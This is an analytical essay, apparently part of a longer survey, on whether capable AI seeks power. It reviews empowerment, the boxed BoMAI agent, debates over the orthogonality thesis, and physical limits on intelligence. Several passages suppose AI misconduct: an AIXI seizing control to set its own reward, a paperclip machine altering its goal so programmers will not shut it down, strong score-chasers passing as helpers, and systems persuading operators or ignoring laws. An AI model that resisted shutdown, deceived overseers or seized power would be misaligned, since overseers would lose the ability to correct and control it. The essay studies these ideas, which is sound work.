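1. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, because it requires the probability *p* of each action sequence given its result. Researchers therefore use an estimate, *q*, and call the answer variational empowerment.
2. Variational empowerment equals *I* − *D*, where *D* measures how far *q* is from *p*. *D* is 0 if they match and positive if they don't.
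3. Hayashi and Takahashi identify *p* with the optimal policy and *q* with the agent's prediction of its own actions. *D* then measures how far the agent is from the optimal policy.
4. As the agent learns, *D* shrinks to 0. They conclude that it comes to maximise empowerment.

The fourth step doesn't follow. *D* is never negative, so variational empowerment is never greater than *I*, and reducing *D* only brings the estimate closer to the true value. The agent has more control only if *I* rises. Some invented values of *D* show what can go wrong.

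| Situation | Actual control, *I* | Error, *D* | Variational empowerment, *I* − *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork, before learning | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| At the fork, after learning | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| At the junction, after learning | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

An agent that learns while it stays at the fork raises its variational empowerment from 1.5 to 2, but it can still reach only the same four rooms. If it learns and also moves to the junction, its empowerment rises from 1.5 to 1.58 even though it has lost access to one room.

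Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions, as Hayashi and Takahashi write it, contains only expected reward and a term for the gap between the two policies. Since *I* isn't in the rule, the rule doesn't support the possible defence that the agent might raise *I* as well. They add that maximising reward often requires an agent to seek control. That may be true, but it is the older argument about power as a means to other goals.

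The third step is also doubtful. A policy gives the probability of an action given what the agent saw beforehand, whereas *p* in the definition of empowerment gives the probability of the actions given their result.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent that has to choose between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, when both bring the same immediate reward. They are right that an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the first, but the example already assumes that the agent seeks empowerment. Curiosity wouldn't always lead to the same choice. An agent that seeks information has nothing more to learn at the fork once it knows all four rooms, while one that seeks empowerment would wait there forever rather than enter any of them.

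The paper reports no experiments. It assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, that the true world is among its hypotheses and that it can approximate its own empowerment. The paper's warning is reasonable for developers who deliberately reward a system for empowerment, but the paper doesn't show that curiosity alone turns into a drive for power. A curious system could still seek power to run more experiments.

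### A general learner with no use for outside power

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a general learner meant to lack that incentive. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a variant of AIXI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes and acts only to maximize its reward in the current one. If the operator leaves the room, the episode ends.

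The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator has left, and by then it has already received all the reward it tries to maximize. Controlling a bank or a power station would therefore not increase that reward. By contrast, an ordinary AIXI that understood how people set its reward could get more reward by taking over the world and setting the reward itself.

BoMAI also has a safer way to explore. In some episodes, a human mentor takes over and chooses the actions. The probability of this is the agent's expected information gain from the episode, multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. If the constant is 0.5, an expected gain of 0.4 gives the mentor a 20% chance of taking over. Information gain determines when the mentor takes over, but the agent's objective is still reward.

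Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it relies on the mentor less and less. These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Meeting the first condition takes so many hypotheses that nobody could run the agent in practice.

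The safety result needs a prior that limits how much information a model of the world can store, and a further assumption that the researchers tested empirically. Under these conditions, the agent eventually learns that events outside the room can't affect its reward. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so early on the agent might still believe that gaining power outside the room would help. The argument also doesn't cover events inside the room, where the agent could gain by persuading the operator to enter a higher reward.

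Even so, BoMAI is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently general learner must seek power over the world. It is unambitious because its designers gave it a short-term objective and a sealed room, not because of its learning capacity. These constraints also limit what people can use it for. It could draft a plan for a factory, but it couldn't run the factory, because it can't affect anything outside the room until the episode is over.

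## Whether any level of intelligence can serve any goal, from 2012

BoMAI would learn equally well whether its operator rewarded it for drafting factory plans or for writing limericks. The orthogonality thesis, which Bennett attacked with his argument about bodies, makes a similar claim about minds in general, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, learning more doesn't give a system better aims, so those have to come from somewhere else. If it is false, a good enough learner might arrive at the same aims whatever objective its designers gave it, and that objective would matter least in the most capable systems.

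People use the name for at least three different claims, and an objection that defeats one of them may leave the others standing.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom proposed the thesis in the same 2012 paper as his argument about shared intermediate goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. The same skill can serve very different goals, just as a good route planner can help an ambulance or a getaway car.

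The idea resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't make anyone act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. On this view, a machine could learn everything about human suffering and still have no motive to prevent it. Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom thinks the thesis can hold without it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs.

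Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer kind of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting what an agent will do.

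He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being easy to build. Even people who knew how to make a superintelligence might not know how to give it the goal they wanted.

### Armstrong's argument in three stages

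In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent can't use them, such as one that takes twenty years to check. For the remaining goals, he argues in three stages.

1. Such minds can exist. AIXI will pursue any reward, but nobody can build it. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with AIXI's powers and some goal *G*, which sets out to design a machine that could run in our world and achieve *G*. If it succeeds, the design describes a possible machine, even though the designer is impossible. Someone who denies that *G* can go with high intelligence must say that this designer would fail. A highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would have to fail too.
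2. If people can build AI at the human level, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and people will do an even wider range of things under threat. Somebody with a gun to their head will fill in forms or put sharks into tanks, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A developer could put the gunman and the captive into one system. A simple part would measure progress towards *G* and threaten a capable part that wanted only to survive. The combined system would pursue *G*.
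3. The same holds for superintelligence. Armstrong considers the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. For this to be true, a builder with goal *G* would have to fail to pass *G* on, even if it saw the problem coming and tried to prevent it. He finds this very unlikely. He is less sure about a weaker claim, that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

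His best argument for the last stage uses an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Suppose an ordinary system with goal *G* queries the oracle about what each available action would lead to, then takes the action that best serves *G*. Together they act as a superintelligence with goal *G*. Someone could replace the ordinary system with one that has the opposite goal, and the oracle would work just as well. Anyone who denies the thesis would therefore have to believe that nobody can build such an oracle.

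Both sides of the dispute about superintelligence can use this example. The oracle is almost pure capacity, and it can serve any use because it has no goal that conflicts with the user's. But what the oracle and the ordinary system do together depends entirely on the ordinary system's goal. The capacity claim and the objective claim both depend on capacity and goals being separable.

Armstrong doesn't think he has proved the thesis for machines that people could build. He sees it mainly as a warning to AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

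### Three readings of the thesis

Suppose developers have built 200 systems, half of them weak and half strong. Each system either helps its users or chases a score.

| | Helps users | Chases a score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | 60 | 40 |
| Strong systems | 90 | 10 |

On the possibility reading, the thesis is only that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The table fits this reading, because it includes strong systems that help their users and strong systems that don't. On the no-correlation reading, we can't infer anything about a system's goals from its intelligence. The table contradicts this, since 90% of the strong systems help their users, compared with 60% of the weak ones.

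On the equal-difficulty reading, strong systems with strange goals are no harder to build than strong systems with sensible ones. The table isn't enough to tell whether this is true. Strong score-chasers may be rare because they are hard to make, or because the developers worked harder on the goals of their strong systems.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defends a version of equal difficulty. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that simply wants paperclips has to answer the same factual questions, so it needn't be more complicated than we are or have a blind spot that stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. Some goals are hard for everyone. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even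 and odd, even if the aliens paid for it.

This version also covers keeping a goal. Arbital would count it against the thesis if an agent that wanted paperclips had special difficulty continuing to want them or building successors that wanted them. But Arbital is describing how complicated the finished mind has to be. Developers train their systems rather than writing them by hand, and a training procedure might still produce some goals much more readily than others.

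The claim that the objective dominates doesn't require intelligence and goals to be uncorrelated. If every developer gave its best systems kind goals, intelligence and kindness would be strongly correlated, but the objective would still determine what each system did. The claim does require more than the possibility of pairing any level of intelligence with any goal. If highly capable systems that pursue a score could exist in theory but training never produced one, or if every such system stopped pursuing the score as it became more intelligent, capacity would determine the goal in practice.

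The claim that a superintelligent system's objective determines what it does therefore holds only if such a system is about equally hard to build with any goal, at least among those that developers might give it deliberately or by mistake. Those goals must also last while the system learns. A prediction of catastrophe depends further on which goals training is likely to produce.

### Stepping outside the game

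Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, the word means a general intelligence like ours, only greater, while in the claim that intelligence can serve any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. They think each claim may be true in its own sense, but that the two can't be combined into a valid argument.

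They illustrate the difference with chess. An adult playing against a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. A chess program's reasoning is limited to the board, which also makes it harmless. To become dangerous, a game-playing system would have to reason beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a system could realise all this but not that some things are more important than winning.

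Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system can reflect on its goal without giving it up. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips would result, because that is still its goal when it makes the comparison. It would therefore usually keep that goal, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine did.

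He also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it will reject the idea because it is intelligent. Similarly, an agent that understands "better" to mean "more victories at Go" can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it when neither affects the game. It will conclude that keeping the promise isn't better, which is correct in its own sense of the word.

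The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't discover a more fundamental value and switch to that. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This protects the thesis, but it also means that no possible behaviour could count as giving up a final goal, because any change of goal would prove that the old one wasn't final. Häggström concedes that the answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

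Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do reconsider their goals and act on the result. Häggström suspects that we do this because we don't know clearly what we want. Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that our final goals may instead be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, that reasoning doesn't change. That seems too simple, since hunger strikers can at least override their drive to eat.

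Häggström's reply works for a machine with one clear goal that it uses to judge everything else. A trained system may or may not have such a goal. If its aims are as mixed and unclear as ours, it might revise them for much the same reasons we do. Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also less reassuring than it may sound, because they accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

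### Agents with a reason to change their goal

Häggström describes one case where a paperclip machine would willingly give up its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and reads its code. The captor will destroy the machine, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it does, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal.

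*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a less exotic case. The programmers of a paperclip machine can still switch it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and it makes its code easy to read so that they can check the change.

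Some invented numbers show how the machine can serve its old goal better by replacing it. Suppose that with the old goal, it would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept running, but there would be only a 10% chance that the programmers let it run. With the new goal, it would make 500, but the chance would be 90%. Changing the goal raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 450.

A change like this makes sense only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. A machine that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues imagine many equally matched AIs that compete so hard that each can barely survive. Each gains a small advantage by replacing a little more of its original goal with one that makes the others trust or fear it. In the end they all have almost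 the same goal, in which paperclips count for very little.

Miller and colleagues treat these cases as violations of the thesis because whether an agent sees the advantage of changing its goal depends on how intelligent it is. They deny that every level of intelligence can keep every goal in every environment. But they accept that almost every combination of intelligence and goal can last in some environment, so their argument doesn't refute the thesis when it is read as a claim about what is possible.

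This case gives mixed support to the claim that a system's objective determines what it does. The original objective explains why the captured machine changed, but it would be a poor guide to what the machine did afterwards. Someone who knew only that its designers had wanted paperclips would not expect it to look after a forest.

### Whether moral knowledge would correct a bad goal

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it would facts about physics, and then correct any goal that conflicted with them. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) treats moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that combines orthogonality with shared intermediate goals.

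In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström points out that moral realism alone doesn't ensure that a sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally. The agent must also be able to learn the moral truths, and learning them must compel it to act on them. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but gives it some probability.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it. We can't multiply these figures to estimate how many hold both views, because realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism.

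Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't protect anyone. A professor of ethics could write excellent papers and give good advice but have no interest in doing the right thing. A strong internalist would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, but such a professor could still exist. A superintelligence could likewise declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it had been insincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

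Arbital explains why the machine needn't be making a moral mistake. It only has to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan will produce, and it can do that perfectly without considering what it ought to do. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence about whether moral truths exist, and a moral realist can accept the thesis. Arbital also objects to definitions of intelligence that exclude unreasonable goals, because a machine that can build structures around stars is just as powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent.

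These replies show that moral knowledge doesn't guarantee good goals, but it might still make them more likely. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton supports this partly with evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to remove a system's moral responses without damaging its general ability to solve problems.

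Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. This may be too quick, because responding well to someone's pain usually means more than describing it correctly. Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the possibility reading, but it would count against equal difficulty. To undermine the thesis, Dung says, one would have to show that only agents with particular goals can have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He considers it an open question whether many different reward functions could train all the abilities a superintelligence would need.

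A perfectly moral superintelligence might not be good for us either. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considered what would follow if true morality meant maximising pleasure. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine uses the rest of the accessible universe to maximise pleasure.

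### Where new desires come from

Hume's distinction between belief and desire also raises the question of how a machine could acquire a new goal. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that an agent can acquire new beliefs by learning on its own, but that a new desire has to come from an earlier desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

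Suppose someone connects a camera to a chess program. The program might learn from the pictures that it is raining, but nothing in them would make it want to stay dry. If it already wanted to keep playing and learned that water would ruin its computer, it could come to want a roof. The new desire would come from the old one and a new belief.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive if it can direct behaviour in many different contexts. They argue that productive desires can't develop out of unproductive ones. They think AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman board-game program, could not improve itself into a general agent, however intelligent it became, and that somebody would have to give it a broader desire.

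This contradicts a scenario of Omohundro's that Müller and Cannon discuss, in which a computer told to maximise its chess performance concludes that it needs more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Much depends on what the computer's goal is about. If winning means reaching certain positions on a simulated board, nothing outside the board is relevant to the goal. But if the computer has to beat actual opponents for as long as possible, its goal already involves the outside world and can give rise to many other goals.

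If Jebari and Lundborg are right, capacity can't create goals from nothing, and we should look for their source in a system's training and design. Their argument is more reassuring about narrow systems than about language models, because training on human text is an outside influence that covers nearly every context people write about.

### Goals that change as a mind learns

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis disputes the assumption made so far that beliefs and goals are separate enough for a mind to improve one without changing the other. According to the summary in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, some of what we call values is tied to an agent's concepts, language and picture of itself, and those values shift when the agent thinks better.

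A sailor who longs to reach the edge of the world can't keep that goal in its original form after learning that the world is round. One sailor might decide to go all the way round, another to visit the most distant port, and a third to stay at home. The discovery made a change necessary but didn't determine the new goal. Cases like this show that intelligence and goals aren't fully independent, but they don't show that intelligent minds will come to agree on goals.

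The essay goes further and predicts that the changes will have a direction. It grants that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible, and that a superintelligence might understand human morality without caring about it. But it disputes that a system which keeps learning and improving itself will keep a simple goal it picked up in training. Where such systems compete, the essay argues, the winners will be those that value intelligence for its own sake, an idea from the philosopher Nick Land.

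A competitor that values paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics and resist changes that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that have to do neither. The essay cites human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave people urges to explore and to win status, and with intelligence these urges led to particle accelerators and category theory. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar case and compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which some small disturbance will eventually knock over.

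The strength of this pressure depends on how much the goal slows an AI's growth. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other uses some of its resources to make paperclips and grows by 8%. After 100 years, the paperclip-maker's share has fallen from 50% to about 14%, and after 500 years to about 0.01%. But according to Arbital, a clever paperclip machine would put off making paperclips as long as growing first would let it make more of them later. If merely keeping its goal lowers its annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, it still has almost 48% after 100 years. The essay gives reasons to think that keeping the goal slows growth at least a little, but doesn't measure by how much.

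Commenters on the essay raised several objections.

- The thesis was always about which minds someone could design, and hardly anyone denies that competition favours some goals over others. This seems right about the possibility reading and about Arbital's version of equal difficulty. The essay's argument concerns what happens to goals in practice, and the objective claim depends on that as well.
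- Competition may not favour intelligence. Ants are enormously successful, and a world where small agents can copy themselves almost for free might favour vast numbers of simple ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.
- "More intelligence" doesn't name a single goal. There are endless kinds of mathematics to pursue, for example, and minds that all valued intelligence could still do very different things.
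- A single AI might gain control early and end the competition. The essay itself treats this as a serious difficulty. The author's answer is that even a sole ruler has to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises, and that the British Empire, for all its dominance, eventually stagnated and broke up.

The last answer is the least convincing. An empire consists of people with different aims who die and have to be replaced, while an AI might be able to copy itself exactly. A ruler that needs intelligence to stay in power can also value it as a means, as Bostrom would expect. None of this would make such a system safe, and the author doesn't claim that peaceful coexistence with people is likely.

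In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen also starts from natural selection but expects something quite different. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so evolution has given them ways of telling good conditions from bad. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that human intelligence grew out of many layers of such evaluations, from taste and pain to feelings and social norms, and that they direct everything we think about.

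Heylighen concludes that a language model has no drives of its own because it doesn't have to maintain itself. Its goals come from its users' prompts, but it picks up people's values as well as their knowledge from the text it learns from. It needs those values to judge what is relevant to a question. An intelligence without values, he argues, would have to consider an impossibly large number of outcomes before it could act. He therefore says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

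This is a plausible account of why current models usually interpret a request sensibly. But a model that has learned what people value has also learned about people who reject those values, and it could use its sense of relevance to help either group. Heylighen says models still have to learn to apply human values properly in their answers. His argument counts against the no-correlation reading for systems trained on human text, but it doesn't show that a capable system can't have a bad goal. A system could also avoid the endless calculation by pursuing a crude goal with rough estimates, as animals do.

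Heylighen and the April essay disagree mainly about what selects AI systems. Heylighen expects users and developers to keep the systems that are useful to them, which favours obedience and even flattery. The essay describes systems that compete with one another and modify themselves. Each could be right about a different period, and a developer that let its systems compete freely for resources would be moving from the conditions Heylighen expects towards those the essay describes.

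### What evidence would separate the readings

A single example can support the possibility reading. Dung mentions video-game systems that learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned them points. These systems had real skill and a pointless goal, though only inside a game. Refuting the reading would be much harder, because it would require showing that no system with a certain level of ability could ever have a certain goal.

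To test equal difficulty, researchers could train copies of the same system with the same amount of computing power but different goals, some sensible and some pointless. They could then compare the copies on tasks unrelated to those goals. If the copies with pointless goals learned more slowly or solved fewer problems, that would support Railton's hypothesis. The researchers could also teach every copy a new science that changed the meaning of its goal, as the round earth did for the sailor. The April essay says that its view would be weakened if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through such changes. Its view would also be weakened if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

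A test for correlation must account for the developers' efforts. In the table of 200 systems, strong systems were more likely to help their users, but perhaps their developers spent ten times as much on giving them good goals. If the difference disappeared once weak and strong systems received the same training in how to behave, capacity wouldn't explain it. The testers would also have to check more than what the systems say, because a strong score-chaser may be better at passing for a helper.

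Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a path could end almost anywhere, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order every path would end in the same place. There may also be some intermediate number of endpoints. Suppose designers started a hundred systems with a hundred different goals and let them learn for a long time. If the systems ended with a hundred different goals, the designers' choices would have determined the outcome, and if they all ended with the same one, those choices would have made no difference. If they ended with five, the designers would need to find out which starting goals lead to which of the five.

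## Limits that neither learning capacity nor the objective sets, from 2017

A system could have exactly the goal its designers intended and learn better than anyone alive, and still take years to cure a disease, because cells take time to grow. People who think of superintelligence as a general capacity to learn sometimes suggest that it would be limited only by how people use it. Several writers since 2017 have given reasons to doubt this. Their reasons also count against the more dramatic predictions that focus on a system's objective, since a system with a terrible goal would also have to wait for cells to grow.

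### Intelligence and its surroundings

In 2017, two years before he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

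Chollet argued that a brain's intelligence depends on its situation. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and noted that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. People with very high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world, which he took as a sign that our environment limits us more than our brains do. He expected self-improving software to be held back too, because the parts of a system that don't improve become bottlenecks. As evidence, he cited science, which he saw as progressing steadily but not accelerating. He wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920.

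The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a similar case that spring. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. Simulations are a limited help, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check them against real processes that run at their own speed. Kelly expected AI to accelerate science significantly, but not to make discoveries instant.

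Yudkowsky replied that Chollet had shown only that a learner needs some experience, which might mean three days or thirty years. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, yet it surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also argued that people often work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of stopping in 1200 for lack of wheat. And a limit may be too high to protect anyone, just as a supernova's heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

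Go is an unusually easy case, though, because a program can play as many games as it needs and losing them does no harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AlphaZero with driverless cars. Both improved through a cycle in which better technology gathers better experience, which improves the technology further. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let bad drivers practise on public roads. How fast a system learns therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes do, as well as on how many it has to make.

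### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to identify which limits would still matter with very capable AI. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would make little difference.

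Amodei suggests asking how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, and what would run short instead. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes, for example, gains very little by hiring another pilot. For intelligence, he lists five limiting factors.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments on cells and animals take time, and many have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
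- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks misplaced fears and regulation have held back nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

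Four of these limits apply whatever a system's objective is, but human constraints depend partly on the objective. Amodei expects an aligned AI, one whose aims fit ours, to refuse to break laws or harm people. A system with other aims would comply with a trial requirement only if somebody could enforce it. Human constraints therefore slow an aligned system more than a misaligned one.

### Thinking time and trial time

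Suppose a project takes ten months, of which eight go on thinking and two on physical trials. Faster thinking shortens only the eight months.

| Speed of thinking | Months of thinking | Months of trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.008 | 2 | 2.008 | 4.98 |
| Instant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

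If trials take up a share *q* of the original time and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the formula is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/*q*, which is 5 when trials take 20% of the time. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes early. The first tenfold increase in *k* makes the project 3.6 times faster, and a further hundredfold increase raises that only to about 5.

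The formula can also be used to calculate, from a guessed speedup, how much of the work faster thinking can't speed up. Yudkowsky guessed that computer chips a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold, while researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up fiftyfold. A fiftyfold gain is possible only if faster thinking can't speed up at most about 1.9% of the work. Someone who doubts the guess can ask whether running experiments on computers takes up so little of the time.

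Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is a tenfold speed-up. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Both would mean progress at least 100 times as fast as usual, but a single year leaves less time for trials that must run one after another. Laboratories can run many trials at once, but a trial that depends on the result of another can't start until that one finishes. If each trial takes two months, a decade has room for sixty in a row and a year has room for six. Adding laboratories increases the number of projects under way but doesn't shorten any one chain of trials.

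### Ten more days of forecast

More computing power or better instruments may also improve predictions surprisingly little. Suppose scientists know a drifting buoy's position to within 1 metre, their forecast error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once it is off by about a kilometre. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days.

Now suppose they measure the position a thousand times better, to within a millimetre. The error reaches a metre after ten days and a kilometre after twenty. The improvement has bought them ten days, and another thousandfold improvement would buy ten more. In general:

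useful days = log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Forecasting the buoy's position a year ahead would require knowing its current position to within a distance far smaller than an atom. Amodei similarly argues that more computing power would extend such forecasts only slightly, and adds that measurement errors may make the gain even smaller in practice.

This limit applies when the forecaster doesn't influence the system. Someone who needs to know where the buoy will be next month can anchor it. An AI that could act on the world might need to predict less of it, but its success would then depend on what people allowed it to change.

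### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to worry about. They divide it into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as our distant ancestors, but we can change the planet's climate because we have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, the agent in Turner and colleagues' theory is as clever in room A as it is at the fork, but it has less power in the room.

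Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent a loss of control by limiting the power those capabilities bring. For example, a company can give a system access only to the files its task requires, or install a circuit breaker that stops the system when it crosses a safety threshold. People who fear superintelligence are more pessimistic about restraining a very capable system, so they focus on its aims.

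If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the objective matters less than it seems, because a system with a bad goal and no access can do little harm. But companies will want to give AI larger tasks and more access. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this temptation and expect market forces to limit it, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. This seems right for error-prone systems, but it is less reassuring for a system that does excellent work on ordinary tasks and has a bad goal that only becomes apparent later.

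The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also depends on how far AI can surpass people at tasks that lead to power. The paper predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In its view, people are already close to the limit in both areas, in forecasting because some of the error comes from chance.

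The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Several systems did about as well as the superforecasters, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving.

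We would expect parity if people had already reached the limit, but we would also expect it briefly if AI were overtaking them. A later comparison could distinguish the two, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

AI has proved more persuasive than many people would have guessed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested it against 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In another experiment, the AI and the canvassers competed to raise real money for charity.

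These results don't refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test because people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading a bank clerk to hand over a password. Still, a system that can change a person's mind about a policy may be able to get a rule changed without anyone acting against their own interests.

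### Ways around the limits

The fivefold ceiling applies only if the project always needs two months of trials. A better learner might choose more informative experiments and need only half as many, which would raise the ceiling to tenfold. If it needed a tenth as many, the ceiling would be fiftyfold. Learning capacity therefore affects the limit, but a project that needs even one trial can't finish before that trial does.

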